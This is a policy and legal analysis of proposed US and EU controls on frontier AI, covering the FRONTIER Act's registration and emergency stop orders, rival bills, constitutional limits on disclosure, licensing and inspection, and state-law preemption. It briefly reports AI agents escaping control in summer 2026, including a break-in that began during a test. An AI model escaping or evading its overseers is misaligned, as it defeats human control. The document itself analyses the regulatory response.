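The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 revived interest in stronger controls. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In a poll that month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, the Associated Press reports. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than licensing and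 permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", which they define as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance or is capable enough to dominate humans.

### A yearly filing that officials can't reject

The FRONTIER Act would, starting one year after enactment, bar a "large" developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. A company that became large later would have 90 days to file. The requirement resembles a license, but the U.S. House text gives officials no power to reject a complete statement because they think a model is dangerous.

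The statement must give the developer's names, offices and three contacts. A private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, though securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% disclose their stakes. The developer must renew the statement every year, and sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or the information changes materially.

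The statement doesn't have to name any model, training run or data center, so officials would know who owns a developer and whom to call, but not what it was training. They would learn more from another duty in the bill, which requires large developers to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A developer that failed to register could be fined $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about 1% of yearly AI spending for a company that just meets the "large" tier's threshold of $1 billion over three years. The US Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to register or stop operating, and the developer would take that order more seriously than the fine.

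### What an emergency order could stop

Section 8 of the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order can apply to any frontier developer, including one in the lowest tier, which doesn't have to register. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a large enough training run, but the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer might argue that a run still below that threshold is not yet covered.

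The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. A final order requires a written finding stating the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must first apply them to the case in a technical assessment. But the bill doesn't require anyone to publish methods, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by never publishing any.

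An order can be much narrower than a shutdown, applying only to certain users or purposes, or only while certain safeguards are missing. An order against Fable, for example, could have covered only its security work. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger.

The order would also cover versions of the model made by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another. It would extend to new models trained substantially on the original's outputs or weights, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model and renaming the copy. It would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer continue the forbidden activity, probably including a cloud company that kept the model running on its chips.

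### Forty-five days, then ninety

The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The Secretary must first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. In that case, the Secretary must explain the decision in writing and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem afterwards.

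The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the request. The provisional order expires seven days after that decision or 45 days after the developer received the order, whichever is sooner. A developer that requests a hearing on day 1 gets a decision by day 31, so the order expires by day 38. If it waits until day 10, the decision may not come until day 40, and the order can last the full 45 days.

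To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, so the two together can last up to 135 days. The Secretary can then renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding each time based on current facts.

The Secretary would have to lift an order once its stated conditions were met or the imminent risk had passed. A developer could apply to have an order lifted at any time and would have to get an answer within 14 days. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully could lead to up to 10 years in prison.

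### Little court review in the first weeks

At the hearing, the department must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase. In federal contracting rules, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer. But the developer must receive all the information behind the order, and the bill has no exception for classified material, so officials might hesitate to rely on secret tests by the National Security Agency.

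No court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to handle the case quickly and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force unless the court paused it.

The June restrictions lasted 18 days. Under the bill, a Secretary could impose a similar provisional order and withdraw it without any court deciding whether the evidence was good enough. The bill still allows claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer that accepted that the law was constitutional but thought officials had used it to punish its political views might not fit that exception.

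Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could immediately challenge in court any order that used another law for this purpose. But officials could use export controls for a different stated reason, such as a fear that China would copy the model. In June Lutnick gave Anthropic no reason, so a court might have to infer the real purpose of such an order from other evidence.

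### Rival proposals

Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico reporting from October 16. A federal district judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model, and the Commerce Department would have to request the order. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. The draft uses the same thresholds for harm as the FRONTIER Act but covers fewer causes: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from control. As reported, it would therefore not cover a model that helped someone make a nerve gas. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

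In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not settled how strong the power to block releases should be.

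The framework that Senator Maria Cantwell published on October 7 comes closest to requiring approval before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, and independent auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a covered model, according to MeriTalk. It is unclear from the reported outline whether a failed audit would block release. If it did, the auditor's approval would work much like a license.

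| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate negotiators' draft | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government; role of the courts unsettled | Auditors check compliance; final say unclear |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of similar size, from three causes | A model the government judges unsafe | Release of a covered model |
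| Proof | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Unknown standard, but a judge must accept it | Unknown; Commerce could demand evidence of precautions | Independent audit against federal safeguards |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| Review | Department hearing; court only after a final order | A judge rules before the model stops | Challenge in federal court | Unclear |
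| Effect on internal use | Order can stop it | Order can apparently stop it | Reported power covers release only | Continuous testing, but the audit comes before release |

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security issue stop orders. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, though those offered to others must also have earned at least $500 million in the prior year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut these systems down, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

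Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. It applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's power over internal use suits such a case much better.

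### What can still pass

None of these proposals had become law by December 4, 2026, and the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas to adopt. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu also wants his bill passed before the session ends. The Senate negotiators had not published any text by mid-September, and senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a broad AI package.

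A bill reintroduced in the new Congress, which begins on January 3, 2027, gets a new number and must go back through the committees, even if one chamber passed it in the previous Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's lead Democratic sponsor, may go ahead without Obernolte on a revised version that would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Cantwell, now the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is well placed to become its chair.

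President Trump is the larger obstacle, because he said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the votes of up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. That makes a compromise with the White House more likely than an override.

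### The case against these powers

Critics of licensing have long argued that it protects established companies. A developer with products on sale can afford to wait for approval, but a startup may run out of money first. This criticism applies much less to the bill's registration duty, which consists of a short form and a fee and begins at $1 billion in spending. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says the bill focuses on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stop orders could also help incumbents, because rivals would gain customers whenever the government shut down a competitor. The requirement to publish final orders with reasons would make favoritism easier to detect.

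Political misuse is a more serious danger. The president can fire a Secretary at any time, and the bill would let the Secretary shut down a company's main product for weeks before any court could examine the evidence. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days but could not lift it. Anthropic's draft is better on this point because a judge must agree first. Court approval need not be slow, since judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, but a judge might struggle to assess complex and possibly classified evidence that quickly. One compromise would let the Secretary act alone for a week and require a judge's approval after that.

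The cost of delay counts mainly against licenses. Suppose a month's review costs a developer and its customers $500 million, and that it would catch a dangerous model that a stop order would stop only after $100 billion in damage. The review is worth its cost if the chance that a given model is that dangerous exceeds:

$500 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.5%

If the review caught only half of the dangerous models, the figure would be 1%. Nobody knows the real chance, but it is probably much higher for the first model with a new level of hacking ability than for a later model that does no more than its rivals. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, which is another reason not to require approval for all of them. Approval before release makes more sense for the few models that can do more than those already available.

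Stop orders may come too late, which is why Fathom asked for earlier tools. The bill's definitions may let officials act sooner than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist now, but the harm could be a year away. A court might reject that reading because it leaves the word "imminent" with almost no effect.

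The best argument for a strict trigger is that a power to shut down models should be hard to use. Congress could keep the trigger strict for shutdowns and give officials milder powers for lesser dangers, such as ordering a developer to repair a safeguard by a deadline. Trahan's November outline includes a power of this kind. With these milder powers, officials could act without waiting for an emergency or exaggerating one.

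The bill is poorly suited to open-weight models. An order can make the developer stop distributing the weights, but it binds outsiders only if they knowingly act together with the developer, so anyone else who had already downloaded the model could probably keep using it. Officials worried about an open model would have to act before its release, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

Supporters of open models could fairly object that this exposes open-model developers to more shutdowns than companies that keep their weights private. The rule on modified models also creates uncertainty, because a small company that fine-tunes an open model with technical help from its developer might not know whether an order applied to it. The best reply is that releasing weights is irreversible and so deserves a closer check in advance. The bill provides for a limited check by treating the release of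 weights as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish the results of its assessments no later than the release, but officials would have no fixed period in which to examine them. A short notice period before the release would give officials time to act without requiring a license.

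## Constitutional and fundamental-rights limits

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act or a rival bill, a developer could still ask a court to block it, arguing that the law violates the Constitution or that an agency had done more than the law allows. The best argument would depend on whether the government made the company publish something, wait for approval, let inspectors in or hand over its secrets.

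### Making a developer publish

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict or compel speech, including speech by companies. A duty to publish a summary of training data therefore regulates speech. Courts judge such duties by one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. For commercial speech, the *Central Hudson* test of 1980 requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test of 1985 is the most lenient. Under it, the government may require disclosure of uncontroversial facts that are reasonably related to a substantial interest, if the duty isn't too burdensome.

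xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013, the training data law, in December 2025. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between models. He was inclined to see the required facts as uncontroversial but still applied *Central Hudson*, since the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to.

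xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. At the hearing on November 18 the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

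California's SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013, because a safety plan contains judgments as well as facts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two other California laws under strict scrutiny. One required social media companies to report how they dealt with topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children, and the court blocked that requirement even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. Ninth Circuit judges have also rejected cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger, just as experts now disagree about catastrophic AI risk.

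SB 53 is well defended against this objection because it mostly requires developers to publish their own frameworks and describe their own tests. The judges in the social media case suggested that a state could require companies to disclose policies they already have. Requiring developers to publish test results is legally safer still, but requiring them to rate a model's danger on a scale chosen by the state would be riskier. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise lawmakers to ask for facts and connect them to the product.

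Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning could affect all these laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California in the appeal, wants the court to adopt a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products. A federal disclosure law would raise the same question, since the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states.

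### Approval before release

A government that forbids speech until an official approves it imposes a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishment after the speech. Requiring a license to release a model is a prior restraint only if releasing a model is a form of speech.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects the code that engineers write for training and running a model, but not the weights. Their reason is that people read and discuss code, while weights are instructions for a machine. Their main precedent is a 1990s case about export licenses for an encryption program written by Daniel Bernstein. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that his source code was speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software or a language model's answers are speech.

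A developer could reply that weights exist to produce text, which Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects as the user's speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, so a law can violate press freedom by restricting a tool that contains no message. But courts have often let the government regulate what software does. In 2008, for example, a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

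Even if releasing a model is speech, a licensing requirement can be lawful with the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and it put the burden of proof on the censor. These safeguards matter much less if the requirement has nothing to do with content. Testing whether a model tries to escape from its servers is about conduct, but a court might apply strict scrutiny to a test of whether it explains how to make a virus, because that test is about text.

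The government could still win under that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think this precedent fits biological weapons better than the more speculative danger of losing control of a model.

The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, which no court could review for up to 45 days, are hard to reconcile with *Freedman* if releasing a model is speech. They also raise a due-process problem, because the Constitution generally requires a fair hearing before the government takes away property or liberty. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let officials close dangerous mines without a prior hearing, partly because an operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. The bill gives the Secretary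 of Commerce 30 days to decide. Anthropic's draft avoids most of these objections by making a judge decide first.

A ban on publishing research about training methods would be harder to defend than a licensing requirement for models, because a research paper is plainly speech. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

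Mark and Scher conclude that the largest obstacle to licensing is not the First Amendment but administrative procedure. An agency normally has to write its criteria as a rule. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review the draft, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90:

90 + 30 to 60 + 90 = 210 to 240 days

This leaves out the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so the ordinary rulemaking process could miss that deadline. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency also needs clearance before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The steps Mark and Scher list for getting clearance add up to 268 days, although they give the total as 208. The agency might have to repeat both processes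 whenever it changed its tests.

An agency can skip public comment if it has good cause. A court accepted this for rules, issued after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that let officials revoke the certificates of pilots judged to be security risks. But judges interpret the exception narrowly, and in 2022 one struck down the federal mask rule for travelers partly because the health agency had skipped public comment. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these procedures. A blanket exemption would remove the public's chance to point out a badly designed test before it binds anyone. Congress could limit that loss by putting the main criteria in the statute and exempting only technical updates.

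### A surprise inspection of a private cluster

Suppose Congress let Commerce Department inspectors enter any cluster of more than 10,000 AI chips, at any time and without a warrant, to look for undeclared training runs. Inspectors arrive at a Texas company that owns 40,000 chips and trains only its own models on them, and the manager refuses to let them in.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused entry. The main exception is for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for others like it:

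1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

The Texas company would first argue, probably successfully, that it isn't in a closely regulated industry. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court listed only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel does not in itself pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The government could argue that training frontier models does pose such a risk. But no federal license governs such training, the state laws are new, and a similar cluster might be used to forecast the weather.

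If it lost, the government would still have to meet the three conditions. Preventing a catastrophe is a substantial interest. Inspectors need surprise to check logs, which an operator can delete in minutes, but they need it less for chips, since nobody can remove 40,000 of them overnight. The imagined statute fails the third condition because it lets inspectors come at any hour and look at anything. The junkyard law limited inspectors to business hours and to vehicles, parts and required records.

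The simplest solution is a warrant. A judge can issue one without telling the company, so the visit still comes as a surprise. Under *Barlow's*, a neutral inspection plan is sufficient grounds for a warrant, so inspectors don't need evidence against the company. If the department drew ten of 50 registered clusters at random each year, each cluster would have a 20% chance of a visit that year. It would have about a 51% chance of escaping inspection for three years, so officials might want to add visits based on risk.

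The inspectors return on Wednesday with a warrant to enter the building, count the chips and check which jobs are running. If they also demand a year of training logs that the warrant doesn't cover, *Patel* applies again. Los Angeles had made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest records. The Court struck this down because hotels couldn't have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before being punished for refusing it. The department should therefore issue an administrative subpoena, an agency's written demand for records, which the company can challenge before it owes a fine. Under *Patel*, officers may guard the records in the meantime if they reasonably suspect tampering. The company could still have altered the logs undetected on Tuesday afternoon, unless the law had already required it to deposit hashes of them with an outsider.

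| Feature of the statute | Legal problem it reduces |
|---|---|
| Registration that warns owners about inspections | Lack of notice under *Burger* |
| Random or risk-based selection under a written plan | Inspectors singling out a disliked company |
| A warrant, except in a real emergency | Doubt about whether AI is closely regulated |
| Set hours, rooms and types of record | Unlimited discretion |
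| Review before any penalty for withholding records | The defect in *Patel* |
| No copying of weights, and penalties for leaks | Loss of trade secrets |

The Fourth Amendment could still apply if the government sent a private auditor. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules.

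The owner of a rented cluster could let inspectors into the building but perhaps not into a customer's encrypted storage. The Supreme Court held in 1964 that a hotel clerk can't consent to a search of a guest's room, and a cloud customer could make a similar argument. A customer has a much weaker claim over the cloud company's own billing records. The government can photograph a site from the air more easily, since the Court ruled in 1986 that aerial photographs of a Dow Chemical plant were not a search.

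### Taking a company's secrets

Inspectors and auditors may learn a company's trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government must pay if it takes them for public use. Monsanto had given federal regulators research data so that it could sell pesticides. For data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, disclosure could be a taking. After 1978, companies had notice under the law that officials could publish much of the data, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for what it submitted then.

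An AI law should state in advance who may see each type of information and what officials may publish. When the federal government takes property, the usual remedy is compensation afterwards, so a developer would find it hard to stop an audit by arguing that its trade secrets are valuable.

Later cases limit how far the government can rely on *Monsanto*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which a grower must give up property, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A developer would argue that its chatbot is closer to raisins than to pesticides, and the government would argue the opposite. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them.

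xAI makes the same kind of claim against California. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The law has no exception for trade secrets, LawAI points out. Bernal accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods to be more sensitive than competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. xAI's claim would be stronger against a law that demanded exact data mixtures or filtering code.

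Requiring confidential access to trade secrets is much easier to defend than requiring their publication, because the secrets keep most of their value. The main risks are that someone leaks them or that an auditor later works for a rival. Due process also favors giving the developer notice and time to object before officials publish anything it has marked as secret. An inspector's entry alone is unlikely to require compensation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land, but it said that health and safety inspections generally aren't takings.

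### What agencies can do under existing statutes

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had tried to use an old clause about the "best system of emission reduction" to move power generation from coal to cleaner sources. Mark and Scher have no doubt that an approval system for AI would raise a major question of this kind.

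They find no existing agency with enough power to run one. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. The act lets the president put defense orders first and collect information from companies. It might support a duty to report large training runs, but Mark and Scher doubt that it could justify a ban on releasing weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but can't punish anyone for ignoring them. The Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic's models and remote chip rental raises similar doubts.

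*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) made it riskier for agencies to interpret statutes ambitiously. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. They must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they can give weight to an agency's careful and consistent reasoning. If the FRONTIER Act became law without a clearer definition of "imminent", a court would decide what the word means. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, as the bill does by letting an official raise the compute threshold.

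An agency must also explain its choices. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags because officials had not explained why they didn't require airbags alone. An agency regulating AI that set a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to address evidence that distilled models can match larger ones. It would also have to explain why it restricted one model but not another with the same hacking score. Congress can reduce judicial review of such decisions by statute, as it has for export controls.

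The Supreme Court also limited agencies' power to impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that a company accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury trial before it pays a civil penalty. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by requiring the government to sue in court for audit penalties.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Since Congress has passed no comparable law, the binding safety rules for frontier developers come from the states. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026; Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025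 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force has to win in court because Congress has not displaced the state rules.

A Justice Department memo created a task force to challenge state AI laws by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The commerce argument has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state AI developers alike is in a similar position. A challenger can still try to prove that the law's burden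 on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefit.

The second argument works only if the state law conflicts with a federal rule. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with "a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) answered that the agency has no power to override state law. EPIC has the better argument unless the agency can identify a specific federal duty that a developer can't meet while obeying the state law.

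A Colorado law would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law would force it to change Grok's answers to suit the state's view of fairness, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later and argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies guard against unintended discriminatory effects while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity.

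On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI law at both sides' request, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The governor signed a much weaker law on May 14, before any court had decided whether the original was constitutional. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) reports that Colorado had already delayed the original law twice and was working on a rewrite. The lawsuit was therefore probably not the only reason for the change.

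The administration did less well in Minnesota, where it supported xAI's challenge to a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A judge refused to block the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Neither case involves a frontier safety law such as SB 53.

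Congress could settle much of this, because a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. But the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress can't order states not to legislate, so a federal override has to give private parties rights or duties. The FRONTIER Act does this by regulating developers directly. A bare freeze on state AI laws would be easier to challenge in court, although Congress could word it as a developer's right to be free of such laws.

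The June 2026 discussion draft would have placed a three-year block on state rules about how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Saxena reports that, according to Representative Trahan's office, the draft would override AB 2013 and parts of California's law on labeling AI content. The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects and exempts general laws, protections for children and states' own purchasing.

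Matt Schruers, whose trade association represents technology companies, argues that conflicting definitions and duties are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith. If stricter state laws survived, as they would under Trahan's November outline, courts would have to decide which laws were stricter. For example, a state might require audits every three months but give auditors less access than federal law does.

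A long moratorium on state AI laws looks unlikely under the new Democratic majorities, since even the Republican-led Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year one from a budget bill.

### Limits in the European Union

In the EU, the main limits come from the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It protects property (including intellectual property), the freedom to conduct a business, and the privacy of homes and communications. EU law may restrict these rights if the restriction has a clear legal basis, leaves the core of the right intact, and is proportionate. A proportionate measure serves a legitimate aim, restricts the right no more than necessary, and doesn't impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit.

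Business freedom is a fairly weak defense against regulation. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a rule that made a broadcaster with exclusive football rights let competitors show short news clips for little or no payment. The AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of training content is much less demanding, and the template for the summary protects trade secrets, so a challenge to the requirement would probably fail.

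Privacy is a stronger defense. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down an EU law that made telecom companies keep data about everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years, whether or not anyone suspected them of a crime. A duty to keep every chatbot conversation for years would face the same objection, but one limited to conversations linked to serious incidents would be much less vulnerable to it.

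Surprise inspections are easier to justify in the EU than in the United States. The Commission can inspect companies in competition cases without a judge's warrant if the courts can fully review the inspection afterwards. But officials must stay within the inspection's stated purpose. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court annulled two inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors beforehand about a separate suspicion, and they found documents about it while searching for something else. The AI Act's provisions on powers over general-purpose models do not mention entering a data center, so a regulator would need another legal basis to inspect one.

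Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only data they strictly need. The Charter requires fair compensation when the state deprives someone of property, but not for every limit on how an owner uses it. Giving officials confidential access to a model's code would probably count as a limit on use, but publishing the code would be much harder to justify.

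Before fining OpenAI or Anthropic over the escaped agents, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The company would have about two months after the decision to challenge it in the EU's General Court. The decision would stay in force during the challenge unless the judges suspended it, and they could cancel, reduce or raise the fine. The judges tend to leave complex technical assessments to the Commission if its facts and reasoning are sound, but they decide for themselves what the law means, including whether the research exemption covers a model that escapes during a test.

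## Public ownership and international control of computing power

A government that owns a computing cluster can inspect it without a warrant, stop a job running on it without an emergency order, and decide whose work runs there. A regulator can forbid a company to use its chips dangerously, but it usually can't make the company lend 5,000 of them to a university that wants to study how models deceive people.

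### Public clusters

Several governments already provide computing power for AI research, on very different terms.

| Program | Size | Public money | Who decides on access | Users and terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Time on existing federal supercomputers, plus donated cloud credits | A 2023 task force put a full version at $2.6 billion over six years | National Science Foundation and partner agencies | US researchers and teachers, mostly for open research |
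| EU AI factories | 19 sites; the largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | About €10 billion from the EU and member states for 2021–2027 | EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, and host countries | Free for startups and small companies; large requests get a fuller review |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and about 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | £225 million for the Bristol machine | The government and its research funding agency | British researchers and small companies |
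| California's CalCompute | Nothing built | Depends on the Legislature | A consortium is to propose rules | Undecided |
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 38,000 chips in private data centers | About $1.2 billion, 44% of it for computing | The electronics and IT ministry | Users pay a subsidized price |

The supercomputers JUPITER, in Germany, and Isambard-AI, in Bristol, both opened in 2025. The British government wants to expand its public computing program twentyfold by 2030. The European Commission plans up to five AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund, and expects private partners to provide much of the money. In California, SB 53 calls for a design for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, by January 1, 2027.

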